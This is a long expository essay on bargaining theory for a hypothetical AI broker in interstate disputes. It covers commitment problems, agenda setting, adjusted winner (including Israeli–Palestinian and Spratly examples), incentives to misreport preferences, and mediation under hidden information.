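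In this example the winner of the bet is also the stronger state, which makes the result easier to enforce. But two frightened rivals might each be 90% sure that the other will be stronger. The efficient policy would then give the whole seabed to whichever state turns out weaker, since that state predicted correctly, and the stronger state would have to surrender everything to a rival it could defeat.

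A declining state faces this difficulty when it wants insurance as an alternative to preventive war. If A expects B to rise and B doubts it, B will readily promise A generous compensation if B does rise. But B would then owe the money when A was least able to collect it. A bet about power is therefore fairly safe when it pays the side that becomes stronger, but least reliable when it pays the side that becomes weaker, which is when it would provide the most reassurance.

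### Limiting the source of power

Chadefaux asks why a rising state, B, doesn't remove its rival A's fear by giving up some of its future strength. In his model, the two states bargain over both territory and the military resources that decide who would win a war. War then never occurs, however large or rapid the shift in power would otherwise have been. A no longer has to trust B to keep its promise, because B will lack the means to break it.

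B can keep more of its army if the rule for later deals rewards strength less. In the territory example, A will accept peace if its later chance of winning is at least 0.30, provided that B then takes no more than it would get from an equal split with floors. If the broker will instead reapply the war baseline, A's chance must be at least 0.45.

States have made such agreements many times. Britain and the United States signed the Rush–Bagot treaty in 1817 to create a demilitarised zone. The Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba before they could change the balance, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 limited a class of weapons. But on 30 July 1914 France ordered its troops to withdraw ten kilometres from the German border, and France and Germany were at war within days.

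Chadefaux lists reasons why such bargains fail, including third parties, domestic politics and the difficulty of separating power from other benefits. If B disarms to reassure A, it also becomes weaker against C. Power is especially hard to separate from other benefits in the case of AI, because the chips and models that help an army also help hospitals and factories. B might accept a limit on warships that does it no harm in peacetime but refuse a limit on computing power that would slow its economy. A would also find it harder to count trained models than missiles.

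### Letting the terms change

If the states can't stop power from shifting, they can write terms that change with it, such as a treaty that ties A's share to an agreed measure of military strength. With the full war baseline, however, A's share would fall from 0.75 to 0.45 and its total would be only 2.55, so A would rather fight.

A treaty that moves the share by half as much works better. A's share then falls from 0.75 to 0.60, for a total of 3.15, and B's later share is 0.40, the same as its war payoff. Setting A's later share at 0.58 instead would make both states slightly better off than they would be in a war, with a total of 3.07 for A and 0.42 a period for B once it was strong. The smaller adjustment also halves the territory that a state can gain by buying weapons. The treaty's weakness is that both sides will argue over what the index should count, and will spend money on whatever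 it leaves out or overvalues.

Scheduled renegotiation needs no index and can account for unforeseen events. But before each review, both states have reason to arm, and a declining state may attack. The states can limit this danger by agreeing at the outset how far the terms may move at each review. Without such a limit, renegotiation only postpones the argument about which baseline to use until one side is stronger.

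### Guarantees and how long agreements last

Outsiders can also guarantee a deal. Walter, in *Committing to Peace*, found that combatants in civil wars failed to implement almost half of the treaties they signed. She attributes this less to disagreement over the terms than to the combatants' near inability to arrange credible guarantees by themselves. The failure rate may be lower between states because they usually keep their own armies after a settlement, while the sides in a civil war often have to disarm.

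Peacekeepers appear to help peace last. In *Why Peace Endures*, Caplan (2017) reports Virginia Page Fortna's finding that United Nations operations reduced the risk of peace breaking down by about 50% between the end of the Cold War and 1999.

Some ceasefires fail within days or months and others hold for years, as Fortna (2003) observes in *Scraps of Paper?*. Sceptics say that strong agreements last because states sign them where peace was already likely. The book tests this by comparing how long peace lasted after different agreements, controlling for how decisively one side had won, how costly the war had been and the two sides' relative strength. Stronger agreements still lasted longer. Demilitarised zones, explicit third-party guarantees, peacekeeping and joint commissions for settling disputes all affected how long the peace held. The controls make the sceptical view less plausible,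 though the parties may have known things about their prospects that no dataset records.

Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, accept that such measures can help but argue that getting the terms right, and keeping them right, may matter more. If one side believes another war would bring it better terms, monitors and penalties will often fail to keep it from fighting. In their data, ceasefires brought about by third-party pressure were significantly more likely to fail. Ceasefires lasted longer when the battles had consistently gone one way, which made it clearer what terms each side could expect.

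These results fit the bargaining models well, and they are also a warning to any great power that hopes to pressure two rivals into accepting a broker's proposal. The pressure may get both rivals to sign even if one would rather fight than keep the terms, and it will probably ease long before the balance of power stops changing.

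## Who decides what is on the table

The calculations so far took the feasible set as given. In real talks, someone must decide which issues to discuss, where one issue ends and the next begins, and which deals to consider. An AI broker that drafts proposals would make many of these decisions itself, and they can affect the outcome as much as the choice of rule.

### Striking out deals nobody would sign

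Suppose the broker in the running example rules out any deal that gives A more than 0.7 of the resource, perhaps because B's parliament has called such deals unthinkable. The table also shows a stricter limit of 0.6.

| Rule | A's share with no limit | A's share with a limit of 0.7 | A's share with a limit of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.600 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.497 | 0.446 |
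| Egalitarian | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.600 |
| Utilitarian | 0.750 | 0.700 | 0.600 |

With a limit of 0.7, the Nash and egalitarian solutions stay the same, and the utilitarian solution changes only because the limit excludes the original one. The original Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is still available, but the rule no longer selects it. A's ideal payoff has dropped from 1 to 0.7 while B's is still 1, so giving each state the same fraction of its ideal payoff now requires A's payoff to be 70% of B's. This moves 12% of the resource from A to B.

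Applying the same limit to both states does not solve the problem. If neither state may take more than 0.7, A's Kalai–Smorodinsky share still falls to 0.557. The limit lowers A's ideal payoff by 30% but B's by only 16%, because B values the last part of the resource less. Under relative utilitarianism, a limit can help the state it restricts. Ruling out deals that give A more than 0.9 raises A's share from 0.75 to 0.80, because relative utilitarianism rescales A's remaining utilities to run from 0 to 1.

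The best argument for independence of irrelevant alternatives is that it makes these manoeuvres pointless. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, A gains if the broker lists deals above 0.7 and B gains if it doesn't, although neither state expects to sign one. The delegations could spend months arguing over whether to list those deals, an argument they can skip under the Nash solution.

The best argument for monotonicity is that no state should have a reason to obstruct the search for new deals, as A had under the Nash solution in the earlier example. Independence therefore matters more when the delegations can lobby over extreme deals, and monotonicity matters more when the broker depends on them for ideas. The egalitarian solution satisfies both, but only if the states accept a common unit for their gains. Neither requirement helps if someone removes the deal the rule would have chosen.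 The limit of 0.6 lowers A's share under every rule, and the broker will probably be the first to know which deal to remove.

A state can also try to take an item out of the talks. Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017), in *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem*, imagine a divorcing couple who apply a bargaining rule to everything except one vase, which a court awards at random without favouring either party. The ruling slightly shifts the point from which the rule measures gains on everything else. In the paper's numerical example, the Nash solution gives the first party 1, the most it could get, and the second party 0.5. A small random shift can't raise the first party's payoff but may lower it, so the second party gains on average with every item it sends to court.

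The second party also gains under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but about 300 times less if each ruling shifts the starting point by 0.01. This favours Kalai–Smorodinsky where states can keep referring islets and fishing zones to a tribunal. The model assumes that going to court costs nothing and that both sides obey the ruling. States are less likely than spouses to obey.

### Settling issues separately or together

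Suppose A and B dispute two issues. A values the first at 80 and the second at 20, and B values them at 20 and 80. Splitting each issue evenly gives each state 50. If A gets all of the first issue and B gets all of the second, each gets 80.

The result depends on the procedure as well as the rule. The states could settle one issue for good before turning to the other, or negotiate both as a package. They could also take the issues in order but make nothing binding until they have settled both. The table gives A's payoff first and assumes that when the states take the issues in order, they start with the one A values more.

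| Rule | Each issue settled for good | In order, binding only at the end | Package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50, 50 | 80, 80 | 80, 80 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 50, 50 | 81, 67 | 80, 80 |
| Egalitarian | 32, 32 | 80, 80 | 80, 80 |
| Utilitarian | 80, 80 | 80, 80 | 80, 80 |

The egalitarian solution does worst when the states close each issue separately. It gives A only a fifth of the first issue and B only a fifth of the second, because it equalises their gains on each one. Kalai's step-by-step property does not prevent this, because it assumes that the final stage can reopen everything.

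Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the order of the issues matters even if nothing is binding until the end. Once the states have provisionally given A most of the first issue, A could still reach a total of nearly 100, while B could reach only about 80. The solution gives each state the same fraction of its maximum, so A gets part of the second issue as well. If the talks started with B's favourite issue, B would get 81 and A 67, so each state would have a reason to fight over which issue comes first.

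Ponsati and Watson (1997), in *Multiple-issue bargaining and axiomatic solutions*, call a rule agenda independent if settling the issues in order gives the same result as settling them together as a package. They proved that the Nash solution is the only rule that has this property along with efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and a weak form of monotonicity. They see the result as a new interpretation of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Settling the first issue provisionally removes some of the possible packages, and a rule that is unaffected by the removal of unchosen options will still select the same package. This is a stronger argument for Nash's axiom than a general appeal to consistency, because diplomats do take issues in order.

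Ponsati and Watson also compared four procedures and found that only the utilitarian solution with equal weights is efficient, symmetric and unaffected by which procedure is used. In the table, it is the only rule that produces the trade even when the states settle each issue for good. It does so by giving each issue to whichever state values it more, so a state that cared slightly less about every issue would get nothing.

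Myerson's result about timing has the same structure, because a plan that covers two equally likely survey results is mathematically a package of two issues, each counted at half its value. So if a rule ensures that no state can expect to lose by settling before the survey, it also ensures that no state loses by negotiating a package. The Nash solution does not guarantee this.

### Linking issues to gain an advantage

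A package can therefore shift benefits from one state to the other. Suppose A and B each value the whole of a river at 100, and a share of it proportionally. They could also build a joint flood-warning system worth 100 to A and 10 to B. If they settle the two issues separately under the Nash solution, they build the system and split the river equally, for totals of 150 and 60. If they settle them as a package, the Nash solution gives A only 5% of the river and each state a total of 105. A will want to keep flood warnings out of the river talks, and B will insist on including them.

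Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, uses international cases to study moves like B's. He treats the issues and parties as things negotiators choose, and distinguishes several effects of changing the issues. Adding or removing one can create joint gains, as with the 80–20 trade, or give one side an advantage, as with the flood warnings.

Adding an issue can also leave the parties with nothing to agree on. Suppose a trade treaty would benefit A and B by 10 each, but B insists that it also settle a border claim. If giving up the claim would leave A worse off by 30 and benefit B by only 5, the combined treaty is worth −20 to A and 15 to B. B would have to pay A at least 20 to sign, which is more than B gains. Sebenius warns that added complexity and unforeseen connections between issues can upset such calculations. A broker should therefore not assume that a larger package is better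 just because it allows more trades.

Some issues are linked before talks begin, because failure to agree on one can affect what the parties would get if they failed to agree on another. *Bargaining with Linked Disagreement Points* models two issues linked in this way, motivated by trade and the environment. Its axioms lead to efficient rules that keep the parties' relative gains equal across issues and reward a party for strengthening its position on either one. One purpose of linking issues is to compensate a state on one for a poor result on the other, and such rules would prevent that.

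### Dividing issues with 100 points each

The best-known procedure for finding trades across issues is adjusted winner, designed by Steven Brams and Alan Taylor. Each side privately distributes 100 points among the issues according to how much it wants to win each one. Every issue first goes to the side that gave it more points. The side with the higher total then transfers issues to the other until the totals are equal, starting with the issue where the ratio of the two sides' points is closest to one. If transferring a whole issue would give the other side the higher total, the sides split that issue.

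*Fair divisions and allocation schemes*, a set of lecture notes from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, applies the procedure to the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, using estimates based on expert opinions and interim agreements.

| Issue | Israel's points | Palestinians' points |
|---|---|---|
| West Bank | 22 | 21 |
| East Jerusalem | 25 | 23 |
| Palestinian refugees | 12 | 18 |
| Palestinian sovereignty | 15 | 24 |
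| Security | 26 | 14 |

Israel first wins the West Bank, East Jerusalem and security, for 73 points, and the Palestinians win the other two issues, for 42. The ratio is closest to one on the West Bank, so Israel gives up part of it. If Israel keeps a fraction *x*, the totals are equal when

51 + 22*x* = 42 + 21(1 − *x*)

This gives *x* = 12/43, so Israel keeps about 28% of the West Bank and each side gets 57.1 points.

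The result is efficient, and neither side would prefer the other's share to its own. Each side could get at most 100 points, and the procedure values no deal at zero, so equal points also give both sides the same fraction of their ideal payoffs. Adjusted winner therefore computes the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. It doesn't account for what the sides would actually get without a deal, so a side that expected the equivalent of 60 points from walking away would refuse its 57.1 points.

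The result also depends on how the broker groups the issues. Suppose it treats the West Bank and security as one issue, worth 48 to Israel and 35 to the Palestinians. East Jerusalem now has the ratio closest to one, so the procedure splits it instead. Israel keeps the whole combined issue and about 35% of East Jerusalem. Each side's total is 56.9, almost the same as before, but the Palestinians lose their 72% of the West Bank.

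Massoud (2000), in *Fair Division, Adjusted Winner Procedure (AW), and the Israeli-Palestinian Conflict*, found a similar effect using points drawn from a survey. When security and borders are separate issues, Israel wins East Jerusalem and the sides compromise on borders. When security and borders are combined into one issue, the sides share East Jerusalem. Both ways of listing the issues sound reasonable, so a broker could decide who governs East Jerusalem by choosing between them.

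Adding up points for separate issues can also misrepresent what states want. A port may be worthless to a state that does not also get the road to it, and security arrangements may be worth more to a state that gives up territory. Grouping such issues makes the points reflect their value more accurately but changes which issue the sides have to share. The sides should therefore agree on the list before they assign points, and preferably before they can predict which list would favour them.

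### Camp David and the Spratly Islands

Brams and Togman (1996), in *Camp David*, applied adjusted winner to the six issues that divided Egypt and Israel in 1978. They concluded that the procedure would have produced an agreement close to the actual one, probably faster and with less sense of crisis. In Brams's example, covered by Pacific Standard, Israel gives 35 points to the Sinai Peninsula, and Egypt gives 20 to Palestinian rights.

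The match is weak evidence for the procedure because analysts assigned the points years later, when they knew what the two governments had signed. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi (2019), in *Efficient Fair Division with Minimal Sharing*, note that others have applied adjusted winner to international disputes "at least theoretically".

The example also shows how much depends on who takes part. The rights of Palestinians were an item for Egypt and Israel to bargain over, and the Palestinians had no points of their own. According to a history from the think tank Brookings (2016), critics faulted the accords for leaving the Palestinian question unresolved, while supporters praised them for laying the foundations of peace between Egypt and Israel. A narrower agenda may have made that peace possible, but a procedure that is fair to the two states can't establish that the result is fair to people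 who are absent.

Denoon and Brams proposed adjusted winner for the Spratly Islands, a group of more than 230 islands and reefs in the South China Sea. China, Taiwan and four members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) claim some or all of them. Denoon and Brams identified four issues (sovereignty, economic development, freedom of passage and regional security) but applied the procedure only to sovereignty. They divided the area into five zones for China and ASEAN to bid on, and the ASEAN states would later divide their share among themselves.

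Three possible bidding strategies for China and two for ASEAN, with no separate bid for Taiwan, produced six allocations. Each gave China and ASEAN between 65% and 83% of what Denoon and Brams assumed they wanted. The figures are attractive, but they depend on where the zone boundaries lie and on treating ASEAN as one bidder.

Treating ASEAN as one bidder was convenient because adjusted winner works only for two sides. With three, some of its guarantees can conflict. Suppose three states each divide 100 points among three issues, as (40, 50, 10), (30, 40, 30) and (30, 30, 40). The only efficient way to give them equal points is to give each state the issue it values at 40. But the first state would rather have the second state's issue, which it values at 50.

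### Issues that nobody can split or trade

Adjusted winner may need to split an issue, and some issues can't be meaningfully divided. Bredereck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Adjusted Winner*, change the procedure so that the parties can sell some items and share the proceeds instead. A limited budget covers the costs of selling, and a mediator can mark an item as unsellable by giving it an infinite cost. States could similarly lease a disputed gas field to a company and divide the rent.

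Selling an item does not always prevent envy. In one of Bredereck and colleagues' examples, one party values the first item at 70 and the second at 30, while the other values them at 60 and 40. They can sell only one of the two, for 20. If they sell neither, whoever doesn't get the first item envies the other party. If they sell one, whoever doesn't get the remaining item is envious even with all 20 from the sale.

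Indivisible items also make the exact definition of equality more important. In another example, the plan with the smallest gap between the parties' payoffs gives them 1 and 2, because it disposes of a valuable item for nothing. A plan that keeps the item gives them 99 and 92, which is a larger gap but a ratio much closer to equal. A broker told to minimise the gap would recommend the first plan, although the second gives each party a payoff more than 40 times as large.

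Sacred issues are harder still. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Camp David II* (2000) contrasts Menachem Begin's return of Sinai to Egypt with the choice Israel faced over the West Bank. Sinai was not sacred to Begin, but the West Bank was part of the historic Land of Israel. Utility theory assumes that a party would risk losing anything if the odds were good enough. Someone who regards land as sacred may reject every such gamble and feel insulted at being asked.

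A broker could leave the sacred issue with the state that holds it and divide only the rest. In the 80–20 example, suppose A declares the second issue sacred and keeps it, and the broker splits the first evenly. A then gets 60 and B gets 10. An even split of both issues would have given each state 50, and the trade would have given each 80. The broker must decide whether the sacred issue counts toward A's gains. If it does, the Nash solution reduces A's share of the first issue from 50% to 37.5%. If it doesn't, any state can improve on an even split by calling something sacred.

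### When the broker writes the drafts

An AI broker could evaluate thousands of possible deals, but ministers will read only a few. Suppose it shows A and B three drafts in the running example and they must choose one outright. If the drafts give A a quarter, a half or three-quarters of the resource, the Nash product is largest at three-quarters. If they give A a tenth, a half or nine-tenths, it is largest at a half. Both menus look balanced because they are centred on an equal split. Independence of irrelevant alternatives does not prevent the choice of menu from changing the result, because neither menu includes the Nash solution, which gives A 0.667 of the resource.

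Omissions can be accidental. The CSIS simulator for Ukraine takes its items from published peace plans, so it leaves out ideas that nobody had published. A broker that learned from past treaties might keep proposing partitions and buffer zones because treaties often contain them. One safeguard is to let each state add drafts and to evaluate them in the same way as the broker's own. This is fairly safe under the Nash solution, because a draft that the rule does not choose cannot change the result.

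The wording of a draft can also favour one side. In the earlier river dispute, A draws 0.3 of the flow today and expects 0.5 once its canal is finished. Under a deal that gives it 0.4, A gets 0.1 more than it draws today but 0.1 less than it expects. If the broker writes that A "gives up" a tenth of the river, it adopts A's preferred baseline and B will seem to owe something in return, whereas if it writes that A "receives" another tenth, A will seem to owe B. The broker could avoid both verbs by stating only how much water each state would draw.

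Designers can test for some of these effects before the talks. They can swap the two states' names and positions in the broker's instructions and check whether the drafts change in the same way. They can also regroup the issues and rerun the calculation, which would take a human mediator much longer. With the Israeli–Palestinian points above, regrouping produces two settlements with nearly equal scores but very different maps. The broker should show both to the parties.

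## What a state gains by misreporting its preferences

The calculations so far used each state's true utilities. A broker would have to rely largely on what the states report, and a state can often gain by lying. In the running example, B has a square-root utility and gets a third of the resource under the Nash solution. If B claims to be risk-neutral, its reported utility has the same shape as A's, and each state gets half. The same lie raises B's share under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution from 0.382 to 0.5.

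### Claiming not to fear breakdown

A state gains by understating its risk aversion because both rules give less to the more risk-averse party. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, found that when two parties divide a single good under the Nash solution, each does best to claim as little risk aversion as it can, whatever the other reports. Yakar Kannai had reached a similar result for several goods in 1977, assuming that everyone knows how each party ranks the possible bundles. If the broker accepts any claim except that a state likes risk, both states will claim to be risk-neutral, and the Nash solution will split the resource equally.

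A is already risk-neutral, so it cannot tell the same lie. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, points out that the more risk-averse party benefits because it has more room to misreport. Anyone who thought it unfair to penalise B for fearing breakdown may welcome this. But a broker that expects the lie could skip the questions about risk and propose an equal split.

The result is less predictable if a state can also claim to like risk. Gómez analyses a case with the same payoffs as the running example. If the reported feasible set is not convex, a coin toss decides who gets everything. B can then end up with anything from a quarter to a half of the resource, and the state that commits to a claim first has the advantage.

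Suppose A announces that three-quarters of the resource is worth only half as much to it as the whole. When the feasible set is convex, the Nash solution gives each party at least half of its highest reported utility, so A gets at least three-quarters. B could make an equally extreme claim and force a coin toss for the whole resource, but the toss is worth no more to B than a guaranteed quarter. A broker can reduce A's advantage by collecting both reports before revealing either.

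### How exposed each rule is

The table shows what B can gain if A is honest, the broker can propose lotteries, and both states agree that having no deal is worth zero.

| Rule | B's share if honest | B's share if it claims to be risk-neutral | B's share with its best lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.382 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Egalitarian | 0.382 | 0.500 | Almost 1 |
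| Utilitarian | 0.250 | Any | 1 |
| Relative utilitarian | 0.250 | Any | Almost 1 |

Like the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party at least half of its largest possible gain. State A's utility is proportional to its share of the resource, so state B cannot push A's expected share below half by lying about its own utility curve.

The egalitarian and utilitarian solutions offer no such protection if each state chooses its own unit of utility. Under the egalitarian solution, B benefits from understating its gains: dividing all its reported utilities by ten raises its share to 0.90. Under the utilitarian solution, B benefits from exaggerating, since doubling its reported utilities gives it everything. Both lies fail if the states have agreed on a unit that they can check.

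Relative utilitarianism rescales each state's utility, so a state gains nothing by lying about the unit, but it can still gain a lot from a small lie about the shape of its utility curve. Suppose B claims that its utility rises in proportion to its share until it has 95% of the resource, and slightly more slowly after that. Each unit up to 95% then appears worth about 1% more to B than to A, so B gets 95%. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the same claim gives B just under half. Peitler's test guards against such exaggeration only where the states know each other's preferences and someone enforces the gamble.

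Barzanti and Mastroleo (2018), in *On the Actual Inefficiency of Efficient Negotiation Methods*, prove that under any efficient two-party method, at least one party can gain by misreporting its preferences if it knows the other's. The proof assumes that the parties' starting point is a possible agreement. If the method treats the parties symmetrically, both can gain by misreporting.

### Choosing from everything the rule could reach

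Stuart Armstrong makes a more general argument in *Lying in negotiations*. Suppose A is honest and B knows A's utility function. An outcome is admissible if the bargaining rule would select it for A and some possible partner. B can obtain any admissible outcome by claiming to have that partner's preferences, so the rule only determines which outcomes B can choose from. Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, these include every outcome that both parties prefer to no deal.

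This seems to conflict with the table, where B's best lie under those two rules gains it only half. But the table held the value of no deal fixed, whereas Armstrong allows B to lie about which deals it would refuse. If B claims to be risk-neutral and to have an alternative worth 0.6 of the resource, A's largest possible gain falls to 0.4. Both rules give A half of that, and B gets 0.8. B can therefore gain more by also lying about its alternative than by lying only about its tolerance for risk.

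B gains less from exaggerating its alternative to a deal if the broker splits equally and uses the claimed alternative only as a floor. B then gets 0.6 by claiming 0.6, and a claim of 0.5 or less gains it nothing. If the broker instead uses the claim as the baseline for the split, every 0.1 that B adds to its claim brings it another 0.05. Claims near 1 are dangerous for A under either rule.

The risk of losing the deal discourages B from exaggerating. If A can really get 0.5 elsewhere and B claims to need 0.6, the broker will conclude that no agreement is possible, although B would have accepted far less. B can avoid this mistake only if it knows A's red line. Armstrong therefore suggests that the honest party could hide its preferences. Another defence is to bargain with many partners at once, since a lie designed for one may fail against the rest. A party can also study its opponent's code,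 history and reactions to work out what it really wants, or choose a rule that is hard to exploit and accept smaller gains. Armstrong adds that when parties bargain repeatedly, the victims of a lie can retaliate.

### When both states lie

With several issues, states can also lie about their priorities. In the earlier example, A values the first issue at 80 and the second at 20, and B values them the other way round. Adjusted winner, the procedure in which each side distributes 100 points, gives each state its favourite issue and 80 points. If A knows B's points, it can report 21 and 79. A still wins the first issue by a point, but it now appears far behind and receives 37% of the second issue as compensation. A's true total rises to 87 and B's falls to 50.

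B can lie in the same way. If both states lie, each expecting the other to be honest, A claims to care mostly about the second issue and B about the first. Each gets the issue it claimed to care about, which is worth only 20 to it, while an even split of both issues would have given each 50.

Lying does less damage when each state correctly anticipates the other's lie. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) models two parties who report false utilities and then apply a rule such as the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. One possible result is the allocation that a competitive market would produce if both had equal incomes. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) extends the analysis to parties who trade things they already own, to larger groups, and to every rule that is efficient and leaves nobody worse off.

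In the 80–20 example, suppose each state starts with half of each issue. In the market-like equilibrium, both claim to value the two issues equally. Many divisions then score equally under the rule, and the states break the tie by proposing the trade that gives each the issue it actually values more. Both get 80, and neither can gain by changing its report.

If the states lie in this way, it hardly matters whether the designers chose Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky. Kıbrıs's equivalence applies when the parties claim that each good is worth the same per unit however much they have, and Kıbrıs suggests that a planner could require reports of this form. Other lies may lead to inefficient results. Rivals negotiating over one border have little chance to learn what the other will claim, so there is a real danger that each gets 20.

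### What honesty costs

Some procedures give no reward for lying. Armstrong's example is a random dictator, in which the broker picks one state by lot and lets it choose any admissible outcome. That state gets the outcome it likes best by reporting honestly. In the running example, the procedure amounts to a coin toss for the whole resource, which is no better for A than an equal split and worse for B.

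Other procedures are also proof against lying when states have things to exchange, although Armstrong suspected that only variants of this one are. Jackson and Barbera (1995) found in *Strategy-Proof Exchange* that the lie-proof rules for exchanging goods are those in which the parties trade at proportions fixed in advance. The broker could announce that a state may swap any share of one issue for an equal share of the other, ask how much each state wants to trade, and carry out the smaller amount. In the 80–20 example, both states would honestly ask for the full trade and get 80 points each. But if the fixed proportions required A to give up half of the second issue for a tenth of the first, A would lose 10 points to gain 8, so it would refuse and the states would miss the trade.

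Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this kind of loss is unavoidable in a basic case. A seller and a buyer each know privately what an object is worth to them, and either might value it more. If participation is voluntary and no outside money is available, no procedure can both give the two parties reason to be honest and ensure that the object always goes to whoever values it more.

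Suppose A holds a port that B wants to lease. The port's value to each state is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1 billion. To keep B honest, the broker can charge B the value that A reports, so that B's own report affects only whether the deal goes ahead. To keep A honest, it can pay A the value that B reports. But if the port is worth $400 million to A and $700 million to B, then B pays $400 million and A receives $700 million. Someone else must supply the other $300 million, which is the whole gain from the deal. The average shortfall is $167 million per dispute, and no other procedure that meets the conditions costs less.

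An outside power might pay this to prevent a crisis, but A and B could then collude to cheat it. If A reported that the port was worth nothing to it and B reported a value of $1 billion, B would pay nothing and the outside power would pay A $1 billion, which the two states could share.

Without a sponsor, the best procedure leases the port only when it is worth at least $250 million more to B than to A, which captures 84% of the possible gains. A fixed rent of $500 million, which either state may refuse, captures 75% and gives neither state a reason to lie. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee 2007) proved that a fixed price loses at most half of the gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

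*Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2017) shows that when outsiders set the price of a single item, a procedure that gives neither side a reason to lie can complete every trade both sides want at that price, but that this is no longer possible with several units or several kinds of goods. The original theorem assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a party however much money it has. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* drops that assumption and finds natural examples in which efficient trade is possible. Even so, a broker will sometimes have to let a good deal fail so that neither state gains by lying.

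### Controlling what each side learns

Armed rivals that fail to reach a deal may go to war. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) examines how far a third party can reduce that risk when each state hides its strength. Its model resembles the one behind the earlier results on secret arming, except that the states' strengths are already fixed. The paper compares a mediator, who can only propose terms, with an arbitrator, who can enforce them.

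Suppose each state has a 60% chance of being strong, and war has the same odds and costs as in the earlier example. A strong state then expects 0.7 from fighting a weak one and 0.4 from fighting another strong one. Both third parties first ask each state privately how strong it is.

By the paper's formulas, the best arbitrator gives two weak states half each, and a strong state about 63% against a weak one. When both claim to be strong, it settles the dispute 44% of the time and otherwise lets them fight. This risk of war deters a weak state from claiming to be strong. The overall risk of war is 20%.

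A mediator cannot copy this, because a strong state offered 63% would realise that its opponent was weak and fight for 70%. The mediator instead mixes its offers, as it did under secret arming. Against a weak state, a strong one is offered 70% two-thirds of the time and 50% otherwise, for the same average of 63%. Two strong states may also be offered 50% each, so a strong state that receives this offer thinks there is a one-third chance that its opponent is weak. Fighting would be worth (1/3 × 0.7) + (2/3 × 0.4) = 0.5, so it gains nothing by refusing. The risk of war is again 20%.

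Hörner and colleagues prove that, throughout their model, the best mediator prevents as many wars as the best arbitrator. This is encouraging for a broker without enforcement powers, because it can compensate by managing information.

Direct talks do worse in this example, with a 30% risk of war. A weak state is more willing to admit weakness to a mediator who may conceal it than to a rival who will exploit it. But with these war payoffs, the mediator does better than direct talks only when each state's chance of being strong is between a half and two-thirds. Below that range, direct talks do equally well, and above it both states would accept an equal split without discussion. If war would destroy more of the prize, the mediator can help over a wider range.

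The result also depends on what the states are hiding. Hörner and colleagues note that Fey and Ramsay found no advantage for private mediation when each side hides its own cost of war. A rival's tolerance for losses, unlike its strength, does not change what a state can expect from fighting. A confidential broker may therefore help states that are unsure who would win, but do little about false claims of resolve.

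As with secret arming, the mediator must be able to quit, and it must also keep the states' reports secret. A mediator that always keeps seeking a settlement is no better than direct talks. An arbitrator that cannot quit is even worse, because there is no arrangement that both states would agree to join.

### What an AI broker could find out

An AI broker could easily hold long private sessions with each side. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that prepares people for mediation and learns their preferences before they meet. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) reports that AI mediators suggested trade-offs about five times as often as human mediators and more often asked people to support their claims with evidence. Suggesting more trade-offs creates more joint gains but also increases the incentive to lie about priorities,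 so the requests for evidence matter.

Experiments with AI negotiators support keeping the information with the broker. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models trading resources and varied what they knew about each other. When copies of GPT-6 Sol learned each other's exact values instead of only a ranking, their total gains fell from 98% to 91% of the maximum, although some other models did better with the exact values. In one set-up, a mediator received the exact values and looked for the deal with the largest total gain that both sides would accept. It came close to the maximum in markets where direct negotiators did better with less information. The mediator received true values, so the experiment does not test what happens when a state misreports its own.

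Even a well-meaning broker can reveal secrets by staying silent. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) models an AI that knows whether a defender is strong or weak and tries to protect the defender. If the defender is strong, the AI says so to deter an attack. An attacker that hears nothing therefore infers that the defender is weak, and the defender can end up worse off than without the AI. Committing the AI to silence in advance prevents this.

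A computer program could make such commitments more credible than a diplomat's word, because both states could test it with invented reports and check how often it quits and what it reveals. Rivals would hardly trust a broker whose rule they could not examine, but a state could use the same tests to search for its most profitable lie. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this problem in AI training, where the people who rate a model's answers may start rating strategically once they understand how the system combines their ratings.

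The broker could infer preferences from past treaties, budgets and votes instead of asking states to report them. Lying would then be harder, because a state would have to act as if its false preferences were real. But a state that knows the broker learns from its choices could still make choices intended to mislead it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains models on people's choices between possible answers. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that a single participant who misreports their preferences can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, the participant gains influence by overstating a preference about something that nobody really cares about. They also prove that any method that gives participants no reason to lie may achieve only 1/*k* of the best total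 welfare with *k* participants, or half with two.

One partial remedy for misreporting estimates each participant's preferences separately, takes the median and allows for errors in the estimates. Under some further assumptions, participants have little reason to lie, and the results approach the best possible as the number of participants grows. This could help a broker that surveys thousands of citizens within one state, but not one that deals with two governments, because the median of two reports is their midpoint, which either government can move by exaggerating.

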